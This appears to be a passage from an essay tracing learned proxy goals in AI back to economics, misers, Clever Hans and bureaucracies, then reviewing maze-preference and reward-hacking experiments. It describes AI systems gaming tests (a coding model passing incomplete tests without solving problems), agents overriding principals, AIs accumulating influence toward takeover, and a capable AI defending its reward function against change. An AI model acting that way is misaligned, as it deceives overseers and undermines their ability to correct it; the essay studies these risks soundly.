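Here u is how much the agent values the outcome x, given its type t, and m is a payment. The designer chooses the outcomes and payments but takes u as given. A training update changes u, or more exactly the parameters that make the system act as if it had a u, so it isn't a payment. Rauba and colleagues say that goals can arise from training and that better reward signals can't be the whole solution. But to use a payment instead of an update, developers need to know what the system already wants, and the theory doesn't supply that.

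Adverse selection also assumes that somebody knows the agent's type. A warranty is informative because the seller knows whether the car is sound. Moving the coin revealed the CoinRun agent's goal, but a menu of contracts would not have, because the agent had no private knowledge to disclose. Developers can also build an agent differently, an option that the buyer of a bad car usually lacks.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019) compare reward functions to contracts. A complete contract would specify the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance, but nobody can write one. People fail to think of everything, drafting takes time, courts can't verify some facts, and the parties may prefer to settle some matters later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that reward functions are incomplete for similar reasons, so a faulty one isn't necessarily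 a sign of poor engineering.

If an agent has two tasks and the principal can measure only one, a strong incentive for the measurable task may draw effort away from the other, so a weaker incentive may be better. This is a formal version of Matthew Arnold's complaint that schools neglected whatever the inspector didn't examine.

Their main example is a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When it is put to work in a room with a vase in its path, it knocks the vase over because its reward doesn't cover vases. A human worker paid by the box would walk around the vase. Her contract doesn't mention vases either, but she understands that it has implied terms, which her employer and neighbors can enforce by docking her pay, firing her or thinking badly of her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation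 against taking them.

Like implied authority in agency law, implied terms are a remedy for badly written objectives, and they would have added nothing in CoinRun. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* comes closer to learned goals when it discusses shame. People learn to feel guilt at the thought of others' disapproval, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest building something similar into machines. This would shape what the agent cares about instead of offering it incentives, much as some firms try to change what their employees want.

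They also suggest that a very capable AI might one day have to be "bought out", that is, offered something to give up its original reward function for a better one. This makes sense only for an AI that already has wants and is strong enough to defend them, because developers who can still retrain a system don't need its consent. A later paper, *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), describes Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work as mostly a conceptual framework and sets out an optimization problem that developers can solve.

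LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses the economic model to define the alignment problem. He says it can arise whenever people delegate a task to an AI system and either its objective function differs from their true objective or one side has information that the other lacks. He adds that the problem also depends on whose objectives count. A predictive policing system may satisfy the police department that bought it but be badly misaligned with the people it sends officers to watch. This is a good reason to treat alignment partly as a matter of governance, whatever one thinks about where goals come from.

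LaCroix concedes that the standard model's starting point, an agent with its own values, is missing in the artificial case. People bring their own values to a job, he writes, but an artificial agent "has no inherent values", because its objective functions are programmed. He therefore treats the programmer as the source of the agent's goals, but nobody programs a learned proxy goal. His scheme can still accommodate CoinRun, because he counts changed conditions among the problems of information, but that classification leaves out what the agent had learned to pursue.

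*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, better describes an AI system's goals as a complex set of generalizations from its training data, the examples and rewards used in training, its instructions and its surroundings. Nobody can know these goals precisely, even under the best conditions.

The economists' assumption that an agent's wants are given is more realistic for a business that rents a finished model than for the company that trained it. The developer can treat the model's dispositions as a training problem. The business can't retrain the model from scratch and has to take its dispositions more or less as it finds them, so it can face a principal-agent problem like an employer's with a new hire. Phelps and Ranson make a similar point in an abstract posted among the comments on Hanson's *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. They found that agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4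 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple shopping task, and that GPT-4 adhered more rigidly to its earlier alignment when they varied who knew what.

### Clever agents and child monarchs

Hanson, an economist, was replying to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had described how AI might gradually go wrong. Christiano argued that machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that people can measure quickly, such as winning someone's vote, than goals they can't, such as helping that person decide whom to vote for. In his account, as AI systems take over more work, companies would increase measured profit by manipulating customers, and police forces would reduce complaints and create a false sense of security. Some systems might also come to seek influence for themselves. People would gradually lose control, and the process might end in a wave of failures from which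 they couldn't recover.

Hanson objected that this is a claim about agency failure, which economists have studied at length. They have found that delegation gets harder when agents can hide more, results are noisier, people are more impatient or afraid of risk, and agents can easily coordinate. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, other things being equal. Their models usually assume that agents reason perfectly, and the rents those agents earn are modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king or queen who needed advisers would be better off with stupid ones. He argued that anyone who thinks AI will be radically different should have to explain why.

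The gold mine example suggests why this is weaker evidence than it sounds. The miner already reasons perfectly, and his rent is only $10. But he can only work or shirk, so more intelligence wouldn't help him. Suppose the employer pays the bonus based on a test of the ore, and a cleverer miner finds he can rig the test for $5 worth of trouble. He collects $30 every day without digging hard and comes out $25 ahead. His employer is left with $970, less than she made before she offered a bonus.

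An economist could easily add this option to the model, but only after thinking of it. Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do, and few describe a principal who reasons less well than her agent. People worry that advanced AI will have options its principals don't know about and will reason better than they do, so the small rents in existing models are little evidence either way about such cases. In fairness to Hanson, theorists in every field leave things out, and someone who thinks an omission matters should be able to say which one and why.

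Armstrong's reply, *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...*, discusses child monarchs. Richard III, the protector of the young Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, reigned for 36 days before his chief administrator removed him. Armstrong argues that economists study agents under strong institutions, where courts and competitors punish the worst betrayals. Hanson's conclusion, he says, depends on such institutions being able to restrain powerful AI.

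Armstrong is right about the dependence, but his examples prove less than they seem to. As a commenter on his post observed, he would have to show that advisers depose child monarchs more often than adult ones, since otherwise the examples show only that being a monarch is dangerous.

Rents may also be the wrong thing to measure. An agency rent is what the agent gains in doing the job, and doesn't include the harm he does later with the proceeds. If the miner saves his $10 a day and eventually buys a gun, the employer's accounts will look normal until the miner uses it. Christiano's scenario could therefore come about with ordinary rents, if AI systems kept accumulating influence and eventually used it against people's interests.

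Whether they would do so depends on what they want, and the examples of monarchs and miners are not much help with that question. Richard wanted power before he became Edward's protector, and Hanson's young ruler likewise chooses among advisers whose ambitions the ruler had no part in forming. An AI developer, however, controls the training that shapes an AI's goals and can change that training.

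## Means that become ends in people, animals and offices

Economists can take an agent's wants as given because they mostly care about what he will do next. Philosophers, psychologists and sociologists have long asked where wants come from. Well before 1950, some of them described people, most often misers, who came to want a thing for its own sake only because it had once been useful.

### The love of money

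John Gay, an English clergyman, published an essay on the foundations of morality in 1731. The philosopher Francis Hutcheson had argued that people often act for the good of others without any thought of their own. Gay agreed that it feels that way, but he denied that anyone is born with such motives. *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* explains that he thought people develop benevolent motives by associating the idea of their own happiness with that of other people.

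Gay used money as an example of a means becoming an end. Some people want money without any thought of spending it, and Gay doubted that they started out that way. He thought they first took pleasure in having money because of what it could do for them, then lost sight of the steps between money and happiness and connected the two directly. He added that an association like this can outlast whatever produced it, so a person may still want money after he has forgotten the original connection or it no longer exists.

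Mill gives much the same account in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He writes that money is originally no more desirable than "any heap of glittering pebbles", because its only worth lies in what it will buy. Yet people come to desire it for itself, and Mill observes that their desire to own it may keep growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade.

The miser has something like all three marks of a learned proxy goal. He learned from experience to want money for its own sake, which he didn't want as a child. While he was poor, wanting money and wanting what it buys led to the same conduct, since either would make him work hard and spend carefully. Once he had more than he needed, the two desires would have led to different conduct, and he went on saving as skillfully as ever. The agent that Langosco and colleagues trained to open chests behaved rather like him when it went out of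 its way for keys it could no longer use.

But nobody trained the miser, and he has no principal who gets less than they asked for, unless his younger self counts as one. Gay's explanation also starts with a person who wants to be happy and understands what money is for, whereas the chest-opening agent started with random parameters.

G. E. Moore raised a different difficulty in *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903). Mill had claimed that people desire only happiness, which he defined as pleasure and the absence of pain. Moore argued that if people desire money for itself, they desire something else too. Mill had called money a part of the miser's happiness, and Moore asked whether the actual coins were supposed to be a part of pleasure. Moore seems right. If the miser wants only the pleasure of owning money, he has found a new source of pleasure but not a new end. He has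 acquired a new end only if he wants the money itself, as Mill's description suggests he does, but Mill's theory doesn't allow that. In the weaker sense of "goal" that Shah and colleagues use, the miser's conduct is enough for money to count as his goal.

Mill didn't regard this as a malfunction, because he thought people come to love virtue in the same way and that life would be a poor thing if they couldn't. He recommended giving someone a virtuous will by getting him to associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain.

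John Stuart Mill had been through such an education himself. In his *Autobiography* (1873), he recalls that his father, James Mill, thought teachers should attach a child's pleasures to whatever benefits humanity. In 1826, when he was twenty, the younger Mill asked himself whether he would be happy if all the reforms he was working for came about, and realized that he would not. He faulted his teachers for relying on praise and blame, reward and punishment. He decided that these had made artificial associations, which his habit of analyzing everything had worn away.

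In this unusual document, Mill reports that the rewards used in his own training had produced the right conduct for years without instilling the end behind it. His teachers had no reason to suspect this, because he was a tireless reformer, but Mill found that he lacked strong desires. He feared that training by reward might leave a person with no lasting end, whereas a learned proxy goal is a lasting end of the wrong kind.

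### The horse that watched people

Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, spent years trying to educate a horse called Hans, using wooden pins, a counting frame and many carrots. By 1904 Hans appeared to read, add, name musical notes and work out the day of the week for a given date, giving most of his answers by tapping a hoof. Von Osten never charged admission and was eager for scientists to examine the horse.

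The psychologist Oskar Pfungst described his 1904 tests of the horse Hans in *Clever Hans* (1907). His main method was to ask each question twice, once when nobody present knew the answer and once when the questioner did. For addition, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. In a separate series, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders and compared the horse's answers when it could and couldn't see the questioner.

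| Test | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when nobody knew it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numbers | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

With the blinders on, Hans got 89% of 56 questions right when he could see the questioner and 6% of 35 when he couldn't. (An earlier set of blinders was too small, because von Osten thought the straps worried the horse, and it left more than a third of the trials impossible to classify.)

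Pfungst eventually found that Hans was watching his questioners' movements. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads up very slightly, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing it. Pfungst noticed the movement in himself only after seeing it in von Osten.

He also worked out how the lessons had probably produced this. At first, von Osten bent down to watch the tapping and straightened up without thinking at the correct tap. Sometimes this startled Hans into stopping, and he got a carrot only when it did. The pins, the balls and the spoken numbers kept changing, but the movement was always there. As Hans improved, von Osten became less tense and the movement shrank, until no spectator could see it.

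For years, "tap the answer" and "tap until the man straightens up" had earned Hans the same carrots. Von Osten separated the two rules himself when he told Hans to count to seven and announced that he would stand up straight at five. He did this five times, and each time Hans stopped when his master straightened. It was as good an experiment as moving the coin in CoinRun, but von Osten took the result for a whim of the horse's that he could cure. He also had an explanation when Hans repeatedly got a simple question about fractions wrong. He said cheerfully that he had expected it, because Hans always had trouble with a difference of one.

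The case is weaker on the mark of origin. Pfungst concluded that the desire for food was the horse's only effective motive, and Hans had liked carrots before his first lesson, just as Bengio and colleagues' bear liked fish. He had learned where to look for the signal that helped him earn them. Hans strained to see the questioner whenever he had blinders on, and he raved and tore at his ropes if anyone tried to tie him, which he had never done before. This could be a sign of a new goal, but he may have wanted to see the man only for the carrots. To find out, someone would have had to stop the carrots for good and see whether Hans kept watching people.

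According to the Center for Inquiry (2013), the scientific commission announced on December 9, 1904 that Hans had been unintentionally trained, not educated. Pfungst objected to the word "training", which he reserved for habits that a trainer sets up on purpose. He called the horse's skill an unintentional by-product of an attempt at real education. When another author quoted him as having written "intentional training", he corrected it in a footnote to "intentional education". The distinction matters here because von Osten sincerely and patiently rewarded what he took to be right answers, and his rewards produced a skill he had never thought of.

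Pfungst's method also suggests a remedy. If von Osten had regularly asked questions he couldn't answer himself, and looked up the answers afterwards, Hans would have earned fewer carrots by watching him. Varied training of this sort worked in CoinRun, where the agent could learn to go for the coin. But Pfungst doubted that any method could have taught Hans to think, so Hans would probably have learned nothing from it.

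### Burke's chickens and Merton's officials

In the 1930s, the critic Kenneth Burke gave the example of chickens trained to come for food when a bell rings. When the farmer later rings the same bell to gather them for slaughter, they still come. Burke was illustrating what the economist Thorstein Veblen had called "trained incapacity", in which the training that once made someone effective makes them fail when circumstances change.

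The chickens respond to the bell competently in new conditions, with disastrous results. But they have learned to expect food when it rings, and they wanted food before they ever heard it. They are like the photographer's assistant who learned that "clear the inbox" meant deleting everything. The chickens also have an enemy in the farmer, who chose the bell because he knew what they would do, whereas the experimenters who moved the coin were trying to find out what would happen.

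The American sociologist Robert Merton repeated the story in his essay "Bureaucratic Structure and Personality", first published in 1940 and reprinted in *Social Theory and Social Structure* (Merton, 1957). Merton later wrote about how to tell a real anticipation of an idea from a faint resemblance. His essay is about officials, and it goes further than Burke's example of the chickens because it describes a change in what people care about.

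Merton argued that a large office works only if its staff behave predictably, so it demands strict devotion to the rules. Orders alone won't secure this, so the office cultivates strong feelings about duty and the limits of one's authority. It makes these feelings stronger than strictly necessary, much as an engineer designs a bridge to carry more than the expected load. This excess shifts officials' feelings from the purposes of the office to the details of the rules, and following the rules, which began as a means, becomes an end. Merton called this the displacement of goals. Officials then can't adjust when a case comes up that the rule-makers didn't foresee, so the qualities that make the office efficient in general make it inefficient in particular cases.

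An official's career also pushes him in this direction. Promotion by seniority, regular raises and a pension give him reasons to conform, and he gradually adapts his thoughts and feelings to the prospect of these rewards. In Merton's account, the extreme result is a "bureaucratic virtuoso" who never forgets a rule and so can't help many of the people who come to him.

Merton's real-life example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew over the South Pole with Admiral Byrd. Balchen had applied for American citizenship, which required five years of continuous residence. The naturalization bureau held that the expedition had interrupted his residence by taking him out of the country, although he had sailed on a ship with an American flag and stayed at a base called Little America, on land the United States had a claim to. Officials said they couldn't treat the base as American soil without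 intruding on international questions.

All three marks seem to be present. Few people probably cared about residence rules before they worked in a naturalization bureau. In ordinary cases, a clerk who cares about the purpose of the rules and a clerk who cares about the rules themselves will approve the same applications, so a supervisor has no reason to prefer either. When Balchen applies, the second clerk follows the rules competently and rejects him.

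Merton is a good starting point for a sceptic who thinks learned proxy goals are an old worry. He considered the rival explanation that officials resist change because they have something to lose. He accepted that self-interest plays a part but thought it too easy an answer, since officials also take pride in their craft. He mentioned pickpockets who delight in stealing from the left front trouser pocket despite the risk. They are better evidence than the Balchen case that a means can become an end, because their habit works against their original aim. Someone who only wanted wallets would choose an easier pocket. The citizenship officials in the Balchen case may have loved their rules, but they may also have feared a reprimand or been right about the law.

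Merton's official differs from the CoinRun agent in what earned the reward. An office promotes people for conforming to its rules, so an official who comes to love the rules loves what his superiors rewarded. In CoinRun, the designers rewarded only getting the coin, but the agent learned to pursue something they had never rewarded as such. Merton's case therefore combines a badly chosen measure, like the one Matthew Arnold complained about in schools, with a lasting effect on the person being measured. This combination is fairly common in machine learning, but it isn't a pure case of a learned proxy goal.

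The other difference is where the love of rules comes from, which Merton left partly open. At the end of his essay, he listed questions for research, including how far bureaucracies select particular personality types and how far they modify them. An office full of people who love rules might have made them that way, or it might have hired people who already liked rules and lost the rest to other jobs. If they already liked rules, they are closer to the steward in Luke, who brought his wants to the job. Merton's argument holds only if the office changed at least some of them, and his examples don't establish how many it changed.

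### Departments with aims of their own

Other students of organizations applied similar ideas to whole departments. In a 1943 article on the theory of bureaucracy, the sociologist Philip Selznick argued that anyone who wants to achieve something large has to act through other people, whose interests then start to diverge from his. Selznick's explanation differs from the usual complaint about servants because it attributes this divergence to the agents' position. The person who began the enterprise still has to solve the problem that prompted it, but the people he appointed now have to defend their budget and get along with their colleagues, which are problems they wouldn't have without the job.

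Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) is a case study of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal agency that built dams and promoted farming in a poor region of the South. The agency handed much of its farm program to the state agricultural colleges, which had close ties to the better-off farmers. The agency's own agricultural staff soon began defending the colleges' views inside the agency, for instance by opposing the policy of keeping a strip of public land around the new reservoirs.

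This department's aims certainly diverged from the agency's, but it is less clear that the work created those aims. Many of the agricultural staff had come from the colleges and brought the colleges' outlook with them. That part of the case is an ordinary conflict of interest, so Selznick's general argument about delegation is a better precedent for learned proxy goals than his best-known case.

Herbert Simon, who later helped found the field of AI, gave the most detailed account of how such attachments form. In *Administrative Behavior* (1947), he wrote that an organization first imposes its values on a new member through authority. The member gradually internalizes them and then, without prompting, makes decisions the organization would approve of. Simon called this identification, and he thought organizations couldn't manage without it.

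He also thought it went wrong in a predictable way, because people tend to identify with their own part of the organization. As a student in the 1930s, he studied the public playgrounds of Milwaukee, where the school board oversaw the people who led the children's activities and the public works department maintained the grounds. The two couldn't agree on how to divide the money, since each judged the question by its own half of the work.

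Part of Simon's explanation was that nobody can consider every consequence of a decision, and a department's narrower aim makes the problem manageable. A maintenance engineer who cares about the state of the grounds has much less to work out than one who cares about the welfare of Milwaukee's children. Hubinger and colleagues later gave much the same reason why training might favor a proxy.

Here Simon is closer to the modern theory than anyone else before 1950. But the school board and the public works department had openly assigned different jobs to different people, so anyone could have predicted which aim each side would defend. His remedy, giving the decision to someone whose job requires him to weigh both aims, also works only if the organization already knows what the aims are. With CoinRun, researchers had to run an experiment to find out which aim the agent had learned.

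### Loyalty by design

Merton and Simon describe organizations that shape what their members care about partly by accident, but others have tried to do this deliberately. In Xenophon's *Oeconomicus*, a dialogue on household management from the fourth century BC, a landowner called Ischomachus tells Socrates that he prefers to train his own stewards. When Socrates asks how he makes them loyal, Ischomachus replies that he rewards them whenever the gods give the household plenty.

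In Xenophon's *Oeconomicus*, Ischomachus explicitly compares teaching slaves to obey with training animals. Colts learn to obey because they are rewarded when they do and get into trouble when they don't. He thinks the same approach works well on slaves, particularly when the reward is food, and that ambitious slaves also respond to praise. He gives better clothes and shoes to better workers, punishes theft, and treats honest stewards almost as free men, giving them a share of the wealth and some honor. He gives up on those who keep stealing despite good treatment.

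Ischomachus therefore claims that a master can use rewards to give a servant a new end, which the parable of the unjust steward leaves out. But he also relies heavily on what his stewards already want. He says heavy drinkers, people who sleep too much and the hopelessly lovesick can't be taught to take care of an estate, but he is happy to employ someone fond of gain, because such a person will see the point of being careful.

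As long as the estate prospers, a steward who has come to love the household and a steward who loves the presents will behave identically, and both will keep getting presents. They would behave differently during a run of bad harvests, but Ischomachus doesn't discuss what his stewards would do then. He does approve of a story in which the king of Persia asks what fattens a horse fastest and is told that it is the master's eye, so perhaps he didn't trust the training completely.

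The economists George Akerlof and Rachel Kranton put deliberate training of this kind into a formal model in "Identity and the Economics of Organizations" (2005). It is much too late to be a precursor, but it shows what changes when economists stop treating wants as fixed. They write a worker's satisfaction as

$$U = \ln y - e + I_c - t_c\,\lvert e^*_c - e \rvert.$$

The first two terms are the familiar ones, income y and effort e. The other two depend on c, the kind of person the worker thinks he is, either an "insider" who identifies with the firm or an "outsider" who doesn't. I<sub>c</sub> is the satisfaction he gets from being that kind of person, e*<sub>c</sub> is the effort he thinks such a person ought to make, and t<sub>c</sub> is how much it bothers him to make more or less effort than that.

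The gold miner from the previous section shows how this works, if we measure everything in dollars and leave out the logarithm. Hard work cost him $10 in discomfort, and his employer had to offer a bonus of $30 on good days to make it worth his while. Suppose she now turns him into an insider who feels $6 worth of shame when he shirks. He will work hard if

$$\frac{2b}{3} - 10 \ge \frac{b}{3} - 6, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad b \ge 12.$$

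The bonus now costs her $8 a day on average instead of $20, so she could spend up to $12 a day on his loyalty without being worse off. He gets $8 for $10 worth of discomfort, so he'll stay only if belonging to the firm is worth at least another $2 to him.

Akerlof and Kranton's leading example is the US Military Academy at West Point, which cuts new cadets' hair, puts them in uniform and spends years getting them to think of themselves as officers. They also argue that close supervision can backfire. The employer learns more about what her workers do, but the workers may come to see themselves as outsiders and do as little as they can. If so, Ischomachus's reliance on the master's eye might have undermined the loyalty he tried to teach his servants.

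Unlike the miner's original contract, this model includes a process that changes what the agent wants, so it partly answers the objection that economics takes wants as given. But the manager knows which identities are available and what each one leads to. If she succeeds, the worker values the effort she hoped for; otherwise he remains or becomes an outsider. The model leaves out the worker who sincerely comes to value something she never had in mind but that looks like loyalty to her.

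### Turing's pleasure and pain

In 1948 the mathematician Alan Turing, who had set out the theory of the general-purpose computer, proposed educating a machine with rewards and punishments. In *Intelligent Machinery*, a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, he suggested starting with an "unorganized" machine, which he compared to the cortex of an infant.

One of his designs works from a table that lists what to do in each situation, with most of the entries missing. When the machine reaches a situation with no entry, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. The machine erases all its provisional entries if the teacher sends a "pain" signal and makes them permanent if the teacher sends a "pleasure" signal. If it has made three provisional entries since the last signal and only one of them did any good, a pleasure signal still makes all three permanent.

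So the machine could pick up useless habits along with useful ones, just because they were there when the reward came. That is close to what happened to Hans, and it seems to lead to the worry about learned proxy goals, but Turing didn't pursue it. He expected that if the teacher used the signals sensibly, the machine's "character" would "converge towards the one desired", by which he meant that wrong behavior would become rare.

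That explanation assumes that a machine that does nothing wrong in training has the character its designers wanted. The agent later trained on CoinRun was a counterexample, because it did nothing wrong in training when it ran to the end of the level, yet its character wasn't the one its designers wanted. Working on paper, Turing trained one such machine until its organization resembled that of the ACE, the computer he had designed for the laboratory, but he found the method a little disappointing because it wasn't enough like teaching a child.

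Turing had little reason to worry about his machine, because a table of separate entries doesn't generalize. In a situation it hasn't met, the machine picks at random, so it will probably flounder, like the agent in Shah and colleagues' experiment that got stuck when they turned its view upside down. A system can pursue the wrong goal competently in new conditions only if it carries over something from the old ones, which neural networks do much better than tables. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), Turing did remark that the teacher of a learning machine would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it. Someone who combined that remark with his pleasure signals would have most of what they needed to see the problem, but Turing drew a different lesson from it, that a learning machine might surprise people.

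### How near the older writers came

These writers come much closer to learned proxy goals than the law of agency or the stories about servants do, because most of them try to explain how an agent came to want something. The desires of the miser and the devoted official need explaining in a way that Aesop's resentment and the steward's need for a home do not. The explanations Gay and Merton offered would still make sense to someone studying neural networks.

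The two closest precedents each lack something the other has. Von Osten rewarded right answers, as the designers of CoinRun did, and got something else, but his horse had only learned a new way to get the carrots it already wanted. The office in Merton's essay does give people a new end, but that end is what the office rewards. Combining the two would give a teacher who rewards only the behavior he wants, sees only that behavior, and in doing so creates a pupil who wants something different. None of the writers discussed here described such a case, though others may have.

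Their remedies differ in the same way. Simon moved decisions to other people and Ischomachus watched his stewards, but neither remedy would have helped with an agent that behaved faultlessly in training. Pfungst's blind tests are the only older procedure that would have worked on the CoinRun agent with little change, because he changed the conditions so that the intended rule and the learned one gave different answers. He used the tests to show what Hans had learned after the horse was already trained. Using them during the lessons to change what Hans learned would have required little more, but in 1904 nobody had much reason to try, since the people who accepted Pfungst's findings no longer thought that Hans could learn arithmetic.

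## What experiments show about goals created by training

Pfungst had only one horse to study, and Hans already liked carrots before his training began. AI researchers can start with networks that don't pursue anything yet, train hundreds of them in different ways, and compare the results. They can also save a model at many points during training and ask every saved version the same questions. Researchers who did this in 2025 and 2026 produced far better evidence of how training changes a learner than anyone had about stewards or clerks. It is less clear whether any of this evidence shows that a model has a goal.

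### Goals, habits and capabilities

Suppose a woman drives to her office every weekday. Being able to drive there is a capability, which many people have without wanting to go. If she sets out to visit a friend on Saturday and ends up in the office car park, she drove there out of habit. If the usual road is closed and she works out another route, getting to the office is probably her goal.

William James used a similar test in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly toward a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they stick to the card instead of going around it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs over it or finds another way to reach her. James took this as a sign of a mind, because Romeo's goal stays the same while his means change. The test is harder to apply to trained networks, because their training may have included the detours. The CoinRun agent had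 spent its whole training getting past obstacles.

Psychologists have another test, in which they change how much an animal wants the reward. In the early 1980s, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson taught rats to press a lever for sugar pellets, then made some of the rats ill after they ate the pellets. When these rats returned to the lever, which no longer delivered anything, they pressed it less than the others did. They had apparently been pressing to get sugar and no longer wanted it. Rats trained for much longer kept pressing out of habit.

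The late versions of o3 that Højmark and colleagues studied did better on this kind of test than the heavily trained rats, because the models' behavior changed with their beliefs about what the grader rewarded.

### What maze agents prefer

Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes that each contained one object with a color and a shape, such as a red cross. Each agent received the maze as an image. It earned one point for reaching the object and lost a tenth of a point for each step that did not reach it. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and copies of these then trained on a second object, making 108 agents in all.

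Then Brown and Young put two objects in the maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including green ones and two unfamiliar shapes. That gave 276 pairs, and they ran each agent through 100 mazes for every pair.

In training, these agents had never had two objects to choose between, so no update had ever favored one choice over another. They might have wandered about aimlessly. They might also have preferred rings to crosses, crosses to diamonds and diamonds to rings, as in rock, paper, scissors. To find out, Brown and Young tried to give every object a single score for each agent, so that the difference between two scores would predict the agent's choice:

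$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

If an agent chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time, it should choose A over C about 88% of the time. An agent with circular preferences can't fit this pattern, whatever scores one assigns to the options.

Brown and Young fitted the scores to three-quarters of the pairs. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted the favored object about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This figure excludes near-ties and covers almost 300 agents, because it includes others that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, although nothing in their training had required them to be.

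Training an agent on a red cross rewards "go for red things" and "go for crosses" equally. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than color did, and crosses had the strongest influence. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, but an agent trained on a red diamond preferred red things to diamonds. Agents that moved on to a second object kept valuing the first object's features, even if the second object shared none of them.

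Brown and Young's explanation draws on theories of animal conditioning. In 1972, the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed that animals learn only to the extent that something surprises them:

$$\Delta V = k\,(\lambda - V_{\text{total}})$$

V<sub>total</sub> is how strongly all the cues present already predict, say, a shock. The ceiling λ is the strongest prediction the shock can support, k is a learning rate, and ΔV is the change in each cue's predictive strength. A rat that already expects a shock when it hears a noise therefore learns little about a light that later accompanies the noise. In Brown and Young's model, an object's color and shape replace the noise and the light, and training stops adding value once their combined value reaches a ceiling.

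For example, suppose the ceiling is 1 and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 0.5 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, the red ring starts at 0.5 because it is red, and the features red and ring split the remaining 0.5. Red ends up at 0.75 and ring at 0.25. Cross still has 0.5, so the agent will choose a blue cross over a blue ring, even though it trained on rings more recently. In the real agents, too, a feature common to both stages gained value and left less room for the new one.

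The full model has 57 adjustable numbers for all the agents together, whereas each network has 4.8 million parameters. Its average error was 0.151, compared with 0.368 for guessing. A version that ignored everything before the last stage of training did much worse (0.204), which is good evidence that early values last. A version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well (0.153), so order seems to account for little of the difference between agents. Brown and Young used one network design and one kind of maze, and ran each course of training only once.

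The study is strong evidence that training created the agents' preferences, because the networks started with random parameters and changing the training object changed what they preferred. During training, an agent trained on a red cross would also have earned the same reward whether it pursued red objects or crosses. It is less clear that the agent's goal departs from an intended one. When the agent has to choose between a red ring and a blue cross, neither choice is wrong, so there is no intended goal to depart from.

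Whether these preferences count as goals depends on how demanding the definition is. The agents reached favored objects through mazes they had never seen, so they come slightly closer to having goals than James's iron filings do. But coherent preferences don't require much of a mind. A moth that always flies to the brighter of two lights has perfectly coherent preferences, and brightness alone predicts its choices. The agents have goals in the weaker sense that Shah and colleagues use, which also applies to CoinRun.

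Rescorla and Wagner's theory about rats helps to explain how the preferences in these experiments form. However, it describes how a noise comes to matter to an animal because of something that already mattered, and their rats had always disliked shocks. The maze agents began training without any such preference.

### Learning how tests can be fooled

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied what a model learns before it starts to reward hack. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on programming problems, rewarding it for the share of tests its programs passed. These tests were incomplete and had three weaknesses that let a program pass without solving the problem. A full set of tests, not used in the reward, measured whether the programs worked.

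The pass rate on the full tests rose to 0.49 around step 100 of training and then fell to 0.12, while the pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. By the end, about 65% of the model's programs were outright hacks, which did well on the incomplete tests but failed almost all of the full ones.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether anything in the model had changed before this became visible. They showed saved versions of the model a fixed set of programs, some honest and some not, and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how, if at all, it could pass without solving the problem. Two other language models scored the answers, and people who checked a sample agreed with the scores 92% of the time.

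The model first improved at judging whether programs were correct, crossing the researchers' threshold at about step 27. It improved at predicting what the tests would accept by step 47, and at explaining how a bad program could pass them by step 103. It did not hack frequently until around step 164.

The answers also helped predict later hacking. Some versions that hacked less than 5% of the time but did well on all three questions were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later. Versions that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time but did badly on the questions reached only 25%.

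One weakness of this method is that its questions mention a limited set of tests, so training on programming problems might improve a model's answers just by making it a better reviewer of code. Beigi and colleagues partly address this. They identified patterns in the network's internal activity that accompanied good answers. Removing these patterns lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed coding accuracy (from 0.61 to 0.59). But the model also produced more ordinary failures, so the patterns seem to affect more than cheating.

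The model also became more candid about its hacks. At step 40, when it discussed programs that fooled the tests, it defended them as correct 82% of the time. By step 200, it did so 14% of the time and acknowledged 74% of the time that they didn't solve the problem.

Beigi and colleagues copied the model at step 180, when it was hacking about 40% of the time, and changed the reward. When they repaired two of the three weaknesses, the copy concentrated on the third. When they used the full tests as the reward, the hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the copy could still explain the hacks nearly as well as before. They restored the faulty tests 80 steps later, and frequent hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

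Beigi and colleagues call what the model learned a capability, which seems right, since a model can stop fooling tests and still be able to. But the fall in hacking doesn't prove that the model never had a goal of fooling the tests, because training on the new reward was changing its parameters and might have removed such a goal. A better test would be to stop training, put the model somewhere that fooling the tests gains it nothing, and see whether it still tries.

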